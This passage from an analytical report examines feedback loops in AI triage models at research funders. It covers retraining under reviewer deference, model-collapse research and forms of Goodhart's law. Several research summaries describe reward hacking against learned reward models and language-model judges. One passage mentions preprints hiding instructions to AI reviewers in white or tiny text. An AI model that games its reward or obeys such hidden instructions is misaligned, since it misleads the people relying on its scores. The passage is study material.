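The penalty works by shrinking the scores, so reviewers have smaller differences to defer to. That may not help much in triage. If a funder flags the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of proposals, reviewers see the same flags whether the scores range from −3 to 3 or from −0.1 to 0.1.

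Hardt also analyses a model that rescales its scores to a fixed spread after every retraining, which is closer to how such a funder works. The scores converge to the ranking of the signal for any positive *a*, however large *b* is, unless the first model ranks everything in exactly the opposite order. The error is measured as the angle between the scores and the signal. Each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.1, this factor is 0.90 for *b* = 0.9 and 0.92 for *b* = 1.2, so reducing the tangent tenfold takes at most 22 and 29 rounds respectively. Adding a penalty changes neither number. With *b* = 0.9, a first model whose scores had no correlation with quality would reach a correlation of at least 0.78 after ten rounds.

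A penalty can also put proposals in the wrong order if reviewers defer more on some topics than others. Suppose *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 for familiar topics, while *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 for unfamiliar ones. Without a penalty, proposals on both kinds of topic end up with their true scores. With a penalty of 0.5, a proposal of quality 1 on an unfamiliar topic settles at 0.17, while a proposal of quality 0.5 on a familiar topic settles at 0.31.

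### A shortcut through the waiting

Hardt shows that an institution could calculate the limit after only two retrainings. The unusual proposal's score rose by 0.20, from −1 to −0.80, and then by 0.18, to −0.62. Without a penalty, dividing the second change by the first gives *b*, here 0.9. The signal part of the label is −0.80 − 0.9 × (−1), or 0.10, and dividing it by 1 − *b* gives the correct score of 1. A funder could do this by running three successive versions of its model on the same set of past proposals.

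The method assumes unlimited data and a constant feedback strength. With only a few hundred labels a year, small errors in *b* can change the result substantially. If the funder estimated *b* as 0.95 instead of 0.9, the proposal's calculated score would be 3, while an estimate of 0.88 would give 0.67. The method is least reliable when deference is high, which is also when an institution would most want to use it.

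### No signal, or the wrong one

If *a* = 0, quality has no effect on the update. The rule becomes *f*ₜ₊₁ = *b* *f*ₜ/(1 + *d*), so each version is a scaled copy of the last and ranks every submission as the first version did. A penalty makes the scores shrink faster but cannot change their order. If *b* = 1 and there is no penalty, the scores never change, and every label matches them. An institution that trains each version only on the previous version's predictions is in this position.

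The signal also includes anything besides quality that reviewers would reward without seeing a score. If reviewers working alone underrate unusual projects, that bias is part of the signal, and retraining will reproduce it. If AI judges prefer AI-written proposals, retraining will reproduce that preference too. According to the theorem, the model's influence on reviewers will disappear, but the reviewers' own mistakes will remain.

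### What rejection does to the theorem

Hardt's model allows some kinds of text to become much rarer in the labelled data, but it assumes that every kind keeps receiving some labels. Rejection breaks this assumption. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes loops in which some groups supply less and less data until they disappear from the training set.

Suppose the funder rejects every proposal that scores below −0.5 without reading it. Then no reviewer labels the unusual proposal, which has a quality of +1 and a first score of −1. If the funder leaves such proposals out of the training data, the next version has to estimate their scores from other kinds of proposal, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those estimates will be accurate. If the funder gives them a default label of −1, their average label is −1 whatever their quality, so *a* is zero for this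 kind of proposal and the score stays at −1.

When reviewers deferred 90 per cent of the time, the same proposal rose above the average after seven rounds. By this reasoning, a careless reading does less lasting damage than an automatic rejection, because even a little independent judgment adds up over the years.

"la Caixa" is somewhere in between. Its experts restore some flagged proposals, so some signal remains even if the rest get bottom-class labels. How much remains depends on whether the experts can recognise good proposals that the models wrongly flag.

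Reading a few rejected proposals at random would satisfy the assumption only if the funder also stopped using default labels. If the funder read 5 per cent of rejected proposals and labelled the other 95 per cent as −1, the average label for the unusual proposal would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1), or −0.9. The model would keep rejecting almost all proposals like it.

The theorem also does not account for sampling error. A kind of proposal that gets three labels a year meets the assumption, but three labels are too few to estimate its average quality reliably. Perdomo and colleagues extend their convergence result to limited data, but the number of labels required grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result offers no practical guarantee for a model that takes whole proposals as input.

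### When the signal moves

The other assumption at risk in the basic theorem is that *q*(*x*) never changes, meaning that a given text always indicates the same quality. When text is easy to rewrite, this assumption can fail, as it did with tailored letters on Freelancer.com.

Hardt has a version in which the signal and the feedback vary from round to round. As long as *b*/(1 + *d*) stays below some fixed number less than 1, two models that start with different scores still grow steadily more alike. The initial model's mistakes therefore fade even if the signal keeps changing. If the signal and the feedback eventually settle, the scores settle too, at the limit the basic formula gives for the new values. If the signal disappears, that limit is zero, which is reasonable because the text no longer contains anything to base a score on.

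Reviewers' deference to the model delays correction through retraining. Suppose a polished methods section used to indicate quality, but a new chatbot makes polish worthless as an indicator within a year. If reviewers notice and judge independently, the next retraining removes the credit for polish. If they notice but 90 per cent of their score comes from deferring to the model, the model still gives polish 35 per cent of its old credit ten years later. If they don't notice, their scores continue to reward polish, and retraining doesn't remove the credit.

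The signal changes partly in response to the model itself. When the model favours a kind of text, weak applicants copy it, and the average quality of the applicants who use it falls. This gaming acts like a negative *b*, at least while the response is roughly proportional to the score, and can partly cancel the effect of deference. But if *b* falls below −1 and there is no penalty, the model overcorrects by more each time, much like the software project that alternates between trust and distrust. With a penalty of 0.5, the swings at *b* = −1.2 would instead shrink by a fifth each round.

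*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies outside change within the original framework. A share *w* of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect but that may change independently. The convergence condition loosens to ε < γ/[(1 − *w*)β]. If the model has no influence on half of the data, the condition allows the other half to respond twice as strongly to the model.

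Outside change moves the stable model, so Lee and Zrnic add up how much worse the retrained models do than the stable model of each round. Their upper limit on this total grows with the distance the stable model travels, multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of the error left after each retraining. At *r* = 0.9, the multiplier is ten. They conclude that retraining on the latest data works when conditions change mildly and fails when the changes are unpredictable.

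Hardt's update rule gives a similar figure. The model ends up 1/(1 − *b*) rounds behind the signal if *a* = 1 − *b*, there is no penalty, and the signal moves by the same amount every round. That lag is one round with independent reviewers, two with half deference, and ten with 90 per cent deference. At 90 per cent, a funder that retrained once a year would be scoring its 2026 proposals by what distinguished good ones in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

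## What model collapse research says about classifiers

Training sets are finite samples, and small sampling errors can build up when each model learns from the output of the one before. The resulting loss of accuracy or variety is called model collapse. Researchers often leave these errors out of theories of retraining by assuming that each model learns from unlimited data. Most research on model collapse concerns models that generate text or images, and only part of it applies to a model that sorts submissions.

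### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 new numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample is always a little closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is on average 1 per cent too small. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1 per cent a round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the original. By then the centre of the curve has also moved, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

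Dividing by 99 instead of 100, a standard correction, removes the bias, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds. The average variance across many runs stays the same only because the variance grows a great deal in a few of them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with this correction the variance eventually goes to zero.

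When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare topics disappear first. Suppose 1 per cent of texts are about a rare disease. A sample of 100 texts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none about the disease. A model that only reproduces that sample will never write about the disease, so no later model can learn about it. If this process continues forever, the topic has a 99 per cent chance of disappearing.

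Shumailov and colleagues showed a milder version of this in a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on text it generated, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well. They produced more of the text to which the first version assigned high probability, and also some odd text that the first version would never have produced. When the researchers included a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

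### What carries over to a model that sorts

A triage model produces scores, so it cannot narrow the range of proposals it receives the way the fitted bell curve does. The machine-written proposals a funder receives come from other companies' language models. If reviewers judge those proposals independently, training on them is not model collapse, because every label still adds information from outside the model, though the proposals may cause distribution shift. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) likewise treats collapse as mainly a problem of generative models.

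When a funder counts unread proposals as weak, or its reviewers copy the model's score, the next model's training labels come partly from the last model's output. This damage should be easier to repair than the damage in the bell curve example. Rare texts disappear from the data when text generators train on earlier generators' output, but a funder still has the proposals in its archive, and people can judge them again.

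### When each model labels for the next

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, calculate how errors grow in such a chain. In their setting, the true label is a weighted sum of *d* features plus random noise. The first model fits *T*₀ examples with true labels. It then labels *T*₀ new examples, again with random noise added, and the second model fits those. After *n* models have been fitted in this way, the last of them labels *T* examples for a final model. That model's expected squared error, not counting the noise in the labels it is tested on, is about

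σ²φ/(1 − φ) + *n*σ₀²φ₀/(1 − φ₀),

where φ = *d*/*T* and φ₀ = *d*/*T*₀. The noise has variance σ² in the final training set and σ₀² in the earlier ones. The first term is the error the final model would have if its labels were real, and the second grows by the same amount with every generation.

With 50 features, 500 examples in each round and a noise variance of 1, the error is 0.11 when the model is trained on real labels, 0.22 after one generation of machine labels and 1.0 after eight. If the features account for as much of the variation in labels as the noise does, giving every proposal the average score would also produce an error of 1.0, so the funder would gain no accuracy by using the model after eight generations.

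The error in this example grows because of the noise, which a triage model does not necessarily add when it labels its own data. Without noise, and with more examples than features, each model copies the one before, so existing mistakes persist but do not grow.

With fewer examples than features, the chain loses information even without noise, because each model learns only the part of the rule that its examples reveal. If there are twice as many features as examples and each round uses new examples, half of the remaining signal is lost each time. After five rounds 3 per cent is left, and the model gives nearly every text the same score. If each model relabels the same examples, the loss happens only once. The networks that sort proposals have far more adjustable numbers than a funder has proposals, so the case with fewer examples than features may be the more relevant one. But these networks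 are not linear, and they have learned a lot about language before they are trained on any proposals.

Dohmatob and colleagues also show that the penalty on large weights that works best with real labels can be much too weak for machine labels. In tests on handwritten digits, the penalty worked better when they based it on how many real examples the labelling model had learned from. For example, if a funder's model has learned from 500 reviewed proposals, the 10,000 labels it then produces contain no more information about quality than those 500 did, so a developer who treats them as 10,000 independent judgments will trust them too much. Adding more machine labels may not reduce the error at all.

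### Chains of classifiers

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image classifiers, each learning from labels assigned by its predecessor. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy at telling low digits from high ones fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations. The colours represented a majority and a minority group, and the classifiers also came to treat the two groups more differently. On a set of faces, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to chance within ten generations, though 57 per cent was already low for a task with two possible answers.

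In a second experiment, each generation also had a new image generator, trained on the previous generator's pictures. With celebrity photographs, the minority group's share of the generated pictures eventually fell to zero. A triage model could not cause this by itself, since it does not produce the submissions. Training on equal parts original and machine-made data slowed the decline in both experiments.

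Each new classifier appeared to be almost 100 per cent accurate when tested against labels from the previous one, so this test did not reveal the classifiers' decline. A funder would see similarly high accuracy if it tested a new triage model on proposals that the old one had labelled.

Unfairness may also appear before other signs of trouble. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies, the gaps between demographic groups widened while the models' text prediction was still stable or improving. These models wrote text, so the study is only indirect evidence about triage.

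### Labels that might be echoes

*Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest theory for triage. It studies a classifier that receives one example at a time, with a label that is either true or a replay, meaning the answer an earlier version of the classifier would have given. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, and only its mistakes on truly labelled examples count.

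Suppose submissions lie on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and all those above some unknown cut-off are good. If every label is true, the model can test the middle of the remaining range, halve the range after each mistake, and find the cut-off after about ten mistakes. This method fails when labels can be replays of earlier versions' decisions. Once one version has accepted a text and another has rejected it, either label for that text could be a replay, and the model may never learn the right answer.

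A cautious rule still works. The model starts by rejecting everything and lowers its cut-off only when a text it currently rejects arrives with the label "good". Every earlier version was at least as strict, so none could have produced that label, and it must be true. The rule can make up to 1,000 mistakes if the examples arrive in the worst order, but no method can guarantee fewer than 500. If the examples arrive at random, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

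A funder would want the reverse of this rule. Its model would start by sending every proposal to review, and would begin to flag a kind of proposal only when a label of "weak" contradicted every earlier version of the model. But a model that only gets stricter cannot loosen again when a kind of submission improves, as AI-written reports did at curl. The theory assumes that the right answers never change and that true labels are never wrong.

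Keeping records is simpler. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that a learner who knew which labels were replays could ignore them. A funder knows which proposals it rejected without a full review, as long as it stores that fact with the label. It is harder to know which reviewers agreed with the model's score out of habit.

### Keeping old data or replacing it

In the bell curve example and in Dohmatob and colleagues' chain, each model learns only from the latest batch of data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic because developers usually add new data to what they already have. They analyse the same kind of linear model but keep every batch, including the first, real one. Batch *i* then makes up 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error as it would if the model learned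 from that batch alone. Over all batches, these fractions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each model learns only from its predecessor's labels, but the batch size grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Training round | Latest batch only | Latest batch only, growing | All batches kept |
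|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small language models on simple children's stories for five rounds. Models trained only on the latest batch got worse at predicting the original stories, while those trained on all the batches did as well as the first model or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means only the starting data. In an image model, keeping old data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

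The error of the model that keeps everything is limited, but by round 100 that model is still less accurate than the first one, despite having 100 times as many labels. If all those labels had been real, its error would have been about a hundredth of the first model's.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. It proves that if even 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop helping. A model that fits real and machine labels together learns a blend of the two. If machine labels make up a share *p* of the total and differ from the true ones by a typical amount *g*, the model is off by about *pg*, and its squared error cannot fall much below *p*²*g*², however large the training set.

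This matters less to a funder than the headline suggests. With *g* = 1, the floor is 0.0001 when 1 per cent of the labels come from a machine. Nobody would notice that in the earlier example, where the model has 50 features, 500 real labels and an error of 0.11 from sampling alone. When half of the labels come from a machine, the floor is 0.25, more than twice the sampling error.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis, each round adds new random noise, and noise from different rounds partly cancels out. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the machine labels follow a different rule from the true ones, as they would if AI judges favoured AI writing, and more data cannot remove that difference. "Collapse" also means error that grows without limit in the first paper and error that stops falling in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list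 other meanings in the literature, including output that shrinks to a few types and the growth of flaws inherited from earlier models. A claim that a method "avoids collapse" may therefore be true in one sense and false in another.

### One fresh label in ten

Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse the case where real data arrives only at the start. In *Strong Model Collapse*, real data makes up a fixed share of a single training set. Hardt analyses the case where some fresh real data arrives in every round, and treats that data as the stable signal. The results are for language models that predict the next word, but the same equations apply to a model that predicts the probability of a label.

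In the first result, a share *f* of the labels in each training set are fresh, and the current model generates the rest. Each round then multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − *f*. With 10 per cent fresh labels, the gap after *t* rounds is 0.9ᵗ times its original size.

In the second result, the institution also keeps all its old labels. The gap then shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *t*⁻⁰·¹ if a tenth of each new batch is fresh. For example, the funder that counted unread proposals as weak estimated that 8 per cent of new-style proposals were strong, when the true figure was 40 per cent. Suppose it now gets independent reviews for a tenth of each year's labels, and each new batch is as large as the original training set.

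| Retraining rounds | Estimate if old labels are dropped | Estimate if all labels are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 29% | 14% |
| 22 | 37% | 16% |
| 100 | 40% | 19% |

If the funder kept everything, closing nine-tenths of the gap would take about 15 billion rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues advise keeping earlier data, but their first batch was sound, so keeping it protected later models from noise. The funder's first batch contains the mistake, so keeping it means every later model learns from that mistake again.

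Hardt assumes that each model fits the whole population exactly, so the results exclude sampling noise. Under that assumption, the bell curve would never narrow. With real sample sizes, the noise matters. Suppose the funder trains on 100 labels for this kind of proposal each year, ten of them fresh and 90 drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. One year's sampling error is about five percentage points. Each new model keeps 90 per cent of its predecessor's error, so the typical error settles at about 11 points. Using one fresh label in ten therefore prevents collapse but leaves the model rather inaccurate. If the funder instead saved its ten fresh labels each year and ignored the rest, after a decade it would have 100 fresh labels and an error of about five points.

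Hardt's result also requires the model to supply "strong" and "weak" labels in proportion to its estimated probabilities. A triage model with a cut-off doesn't do this. If it estimates that 8 per cent of new-style proposals are strong, it labels all of them weak. The only "strong" labels then come from the fresh tenth, which contributes four in every 100, so the next estimate is 4 per cent and stays there however many times the funder retrains the model. *Data Feedback Loops* makes the related point that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

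The main theoretical results differ in three assumptions.

| Source | Old data | Real data after the start | Error in the machine labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Dropped | None | New random noise each round | Error grows every round |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | None | New random noise each round | Error stays below 1.64 times the first model's |
| *Strong Model Collapse* | One mixed set | A fixed share | A lasting difference from the truth | Error stops falling as data grows |
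| Hardt | Dropped or kept | Some every round | Only the current model's own error | Error shrinks towards zero |

A funder's data may fit several rows at once. The funder gets fresh reviews every year, keeps its old labels, and may have default labels that are all wrong in the same direction. That shared error would be the most worrying, because neither more data nor more rounds would remove it.

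### Mixing and filtering

Machine labels can still be useful if an institution has some true labels to check them against. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, consider an institution that has an old model but no longer has its training data. It uses the old model to label new texts, trains a second model on those labels, and blends the two models' scores. In their linear setting, the best blend beats the old model for almost any choice of penalties, even though neither model was trained on new true labels.

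The gain arises because the penalty in the second model's training pulls its scores closer to the average than the first model's. If the first model's scores were too extreme, mixing in some of the second model's scores corrects them. If they were too close to the average, the best blend gives the second model a negative weight, which moves the scores away from it. Machine labels alone cannot show which case applies, but Dang and colleagues prove that a small set of examples with true labels is enough to estimate the best blend. They test on cases like those the first model was trained on, so the method offers no protection when the meaning of a feature changes, as it did at curl.

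Filtering is the other common remedy, and detectors of AI-written text are one way to do it. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies an ideal case in which a text generator can recognise exact copies of its own past output. If a known number of genuine examples is always enough to learn from, the generator can ignore the copies and lose nothing. If the number depends on what it is trying to learn, no method succeeds in some cases where learning would be possible without the copies. Discarding every match can then discard real information, because a genuine example may match something the generator has already produced. A funder's filter has a harder task because it must recognise text from other companies' models by its style.

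People can also filter the data by choosing which machine-made items go into the next training set. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and users shown one of each prefer the first 60 per cent of the time. If the next model trains only on the texts that users pick from random pairs, the first style's share rises to 55 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after ten. If user picks make up only half of each training set, and the other half is a fixed collection of reference texts split evenly between the two styles, the share settles at about 55 per cent.

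Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that users' tastes may drift towards whatever the model shows them. In their analysis, a model trained only on chosen items can then lock in an item that starts with a large enough lead, both in the model's output and in users' tastes. With enough reference data, the outcome no longer depends on which item started ahead, but their proof requires far more reference data than machine-made data. The study concerns generators, but something similar could happen in triage if reviewers mostly read the proposals that the model favours and come to see them as the standard for a good proposal. The reviewers' scores would then drift even if they never saw the model's scores.

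## How decisions drift from their purpose

A funder can retrain its triage model every year and still end up funding weaker science, because the model's score is only a proxy for what the funder wants. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities.

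### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can lose touch with a goal.

Regressional Goodhart affects any imperfect measure, even if nobody changes their behaviour. If a score equals quality plus random error, the highest-scoring proposals tend to have lucky errors as well as high quality. A funder that takes the top tenth will find them good, but less good than their scores suggested.

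In extremal Goodhart, a measure reaches values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Perhaps methods sections in past proposals ran from two to five pages, and the longer ones tended to reflect better planning. A model that learned this pattern might give its highest score to a chatbot's 40-page methods section, although no reviewer has judged one that long.

Causal Goodhart comes from the institution's own intervention. A funder might notice that strong proposals usually include a table of risks, and add a ready-made one to its application form. Every proposal then has a risk table, but the projects are no better planned, so the table no longer predicts which proposals are strong.

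Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the institution's. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic text. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category cases where the institution's own reward causes the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A software project that paid for every bug report, confirmed or not, would make the same mistake.

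The forms often occur together. For example, a submitter can exploit a model's random errors by writing many drafts, which chatbots have made easy, and sending the one that scores best.

### Twenty drafts of one proposal

Suppose a submission's score is its quality plus drafting luck, meaning the effect its wording happens to have on the model's score. Quality and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 10 per cent of submissions pass.

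The two variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the threshold at 1.81. The scores above it average 2.48. Quality and luck contribute equally to that figure, so the submissions that pass have an average quality of 1.24.

Now one submitter has a chatbot write 20 drafts about the same project, scores them on a copy of the model and sends the best one. The project's quality stays the same, but the luck of the best draft averages 1.87, with a standard deviation of 0.53, and is close enough to a bell curve for a rough calculation. Scores for submitters who do this therefore average 1.87, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.28), or 1.13. The old threshold of 1.81 is just below that average, so about 52 per cent of them pass.

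The submissions that pass score on average 0.87 above their group's mean. Quality accounts for 1/1.28, or 78 per cent, of the variance in these scores, so it also accounts for 78 per cent of the 0.87. The average quality of the submissions that pass is therefore about 0.68, down from 1.24.

If many people do this, too many submissions clear the threshold, and the institution raises it until only 10 per cent pass. The table shows the results, calculated without the bell-curve shortcut.

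| Submitters who send the best of 20 drafts | Threshold | One-draft submitters who pass | Twenty-draft submitters who pass | Average quality of everything that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 10% | – | 1.24 |
| One in ten | 2.13 | 7% | 40% | 1.16 |
| Half | 2.90 | 2% | 18% | 1.32 |
| All | 3.32 | – | 10% | 1.52 |

Raising the threshold limits how many submissions pass but does not make the competition fair. A submission with a quality of 2 is better than about 98 per cent of the others. With one draft, its chance of passing falls from 57 per cent at the original threshold to 18 per cent at the raised threshold, when half of the submitters redraft. With 20 drafts, it would still have a 98 per cent chance at the raised threshold.

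Average quality is highest when everyone redrafts. The best of 20 drafts varies less than a single draft, so luck accounts for less of the difference between submissions. The institution benefits, but every submitter now has to produce 20 drafts to keep up.

That result depends on luck following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of a goal and an error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and more common than extreme quality, a higher score can mean lower quality among the top scores.

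A quirk in the model could produce errors of this kind. Suppose one draft in 50 happens to contain a phrase that adds 5 points to the score. With one draft each, 2 per cent of submissions have the phrase, and the average quality of those that pass is about 1.05. With 20 drafts each, a third of submissions have it. These take nearly all the places, and average quality falls to about 0.8, so universal redrafting harms the institution as well.

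### What happens when software optimises a learned score

Companies that build language models have studied this problem for years, because they often train their models against a learned score. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgment, and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by picking the best of many or by further training. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score eventually fell. For the version with further training, their formula for the gold score is

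*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. The slope of the curve is α − β log *d* − β, so the gold score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. It returns to its starting value where log *d* = α/β, at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would not notice passing either point.

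The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent overoptimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new law that relates performance to the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it fits their experiments with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. A score trained on a funder's few hundred labels a year should therefore withstand less optimisation than one trained on many thousands.

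Newer methods can delay the fall in performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for counselling and creative writing. With ordinary training, the reward kept rising while performance on separate tests began to drop. When the researchers kept changing the penalties during training, performance improved for much longer and ended above the best result from ordinary training.

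A better judge may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with simple judges showed severe reward hacking, meaning they earned high scores without doing better work. Models trained with judges that reason before scoring earned higher scores from both those judges and a larger one. But the larger judge was also a language model, so the answers may have improved, or both judges may have overrated them.

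In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), ordinary AI judges preferred a language model's version of a paper section to a human expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases. Tuning the scoring criteria on expert-written sections reversed that preference. Criteria tuned this way could still reward features that mark a text as human-written, and submitters can imitate those too.

In triage, submitters optimise their submissions against the institution's model, whose score is a proxy for quality. Unless the institution pays people to judge submissions independently, it cannot tell whether further optimisation is improving the submissions or only raising their scores.

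### Revising papers to please an AI reviewer

Several experiments have tested how far revision can raise an AI reviewer's score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had a language model rewrite each one in response to an AI review. A single rewrite, which cost about 25 cents, raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The rewriting added hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". Some edits went beyond wording, but Baumann and colleagues judged most of those to be invented interpretations of the results. They did not ask people to score the rewritten papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether human ratings would also have risen.

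Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yang and colleagues repeatedly revised each paper's presentation in response to AI feedback, without changing its evidence. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. The gain came from presentation, though clearer presentation can have some value of its own.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a larger test on 984 papers in computational linguistics. One language model reviewed each paper, edited it in response and repeated this ten times. When the model could make only superficial edits, 36 per cent of the papers ended with a higher score and 22 per cent with a lower one.

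The first figure exaggerates the effect, because an AI reviewer's scores vary even when the paper doesn't. When Hatzel and colleagues had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly, 27 per cent scored higher and 28 per cent scored lower. Editing therefore modestly shifted the balance between higher and lower scores. A prompt based on the one Baumann and colleagues used had no clear effect, and permission to invent results raised scores no more than superficial editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that invented results may have contradicted other parts of the papers, or that the model's safeguards stopped it from inventing much. They did not have people review the edited papers either, and say this is needed.

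*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) included a human check. In its simulation, one revision guided by AI reviews raised the AI score by 0.30 points for machine-written papers and by 0.36 for human-written ones. People then compared 22 machine-written papers with their revisions. They found improvement on 81 (47 per cent) of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could address.

This is limited evidence of real improvement. The people judged individual passages and did not score whole papers. The machine-written papers also reported results predicted by a language model rather than obtained from experiments, so a revision could make such a paper clearer without making it scientifically sound.

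In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial with 354 economics students, teaching assistants could accept, edit or ignore an AI system's suggestions before sending feedback. Students who received this feedback wrote revisions that got higher human ratings than those of students whose feedback the assistants had written alone. The assistants filtered the AI's advice, and the students had no AI score to aim for, so the trial tests the effect of good feedback more than the effect of gaming a score.

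AI reviewers can also find real faults. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) cites pilots at two conferences in which 35.4 per cent of theory-paper authors reported finding gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The figure relies on self-reports, but a gap in a proof is a fault whether or not fixing it raises the score a model gives the paper.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI and human scores for 36 research proposals from people working with an AI and 34 from people working with another person. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 and the others 3.76, while the human panel gave both groups an average of 3.605. The samples and the gap are small, but a funder using the AI scores would have seen an advantage for AI-assisted proposals that its human reviewers did not.

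On this evidence, revising for an AI reviewer raises scores from that reviewer more reliably than scores from people. The largest experiments didn't have human reviewers judge the revisions, so it is unknown how much of the gain people would recognise.

### How retraining hides the drift

An institution normally checks a new version of its model against recent labels that it kept out of training. If reviewers deferred to the old model's scores when assigning those labels, this check can show improvement while the model gets worse.

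Suppose each label is a weighted average of a reviewer's own judgment and the model's score, with weight *b* on the score. Judgments and scores have the same spread, and the correlation between them is ρ. The institution cannot see ρ. It sees only the correlation between its labels and the scores, which is

[(1 − *b*)ρ + *b*] / √[(1 − *b*)² + *b*² + 2*b*(1 − *b*)ρ].

| Weight on the model's score, *b* | Agreement with reviewers' own judgment, ρ | Agreement the institution measures |
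|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the model's score reflects reviewers' judgment much less than before, but its measured performance has gone up. In the third row, the score is unrelated to their judgment, but the institution still measures about the same agreement as at the start.

Without retraining, the institution might notice the model's accuracy falling as submissions changed. Retraining removes that warning by fitting the model to the newest labels each time. The new version will also tend to beat the old one on those labels, which looks like a reason to keep retraining. The pass rate won't show the problem either if the institution resets the threshold each year. In the example of the 20 drafts, exactly 10 per cent of submissions pass in every row of the table.

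### Measures that would reveal it

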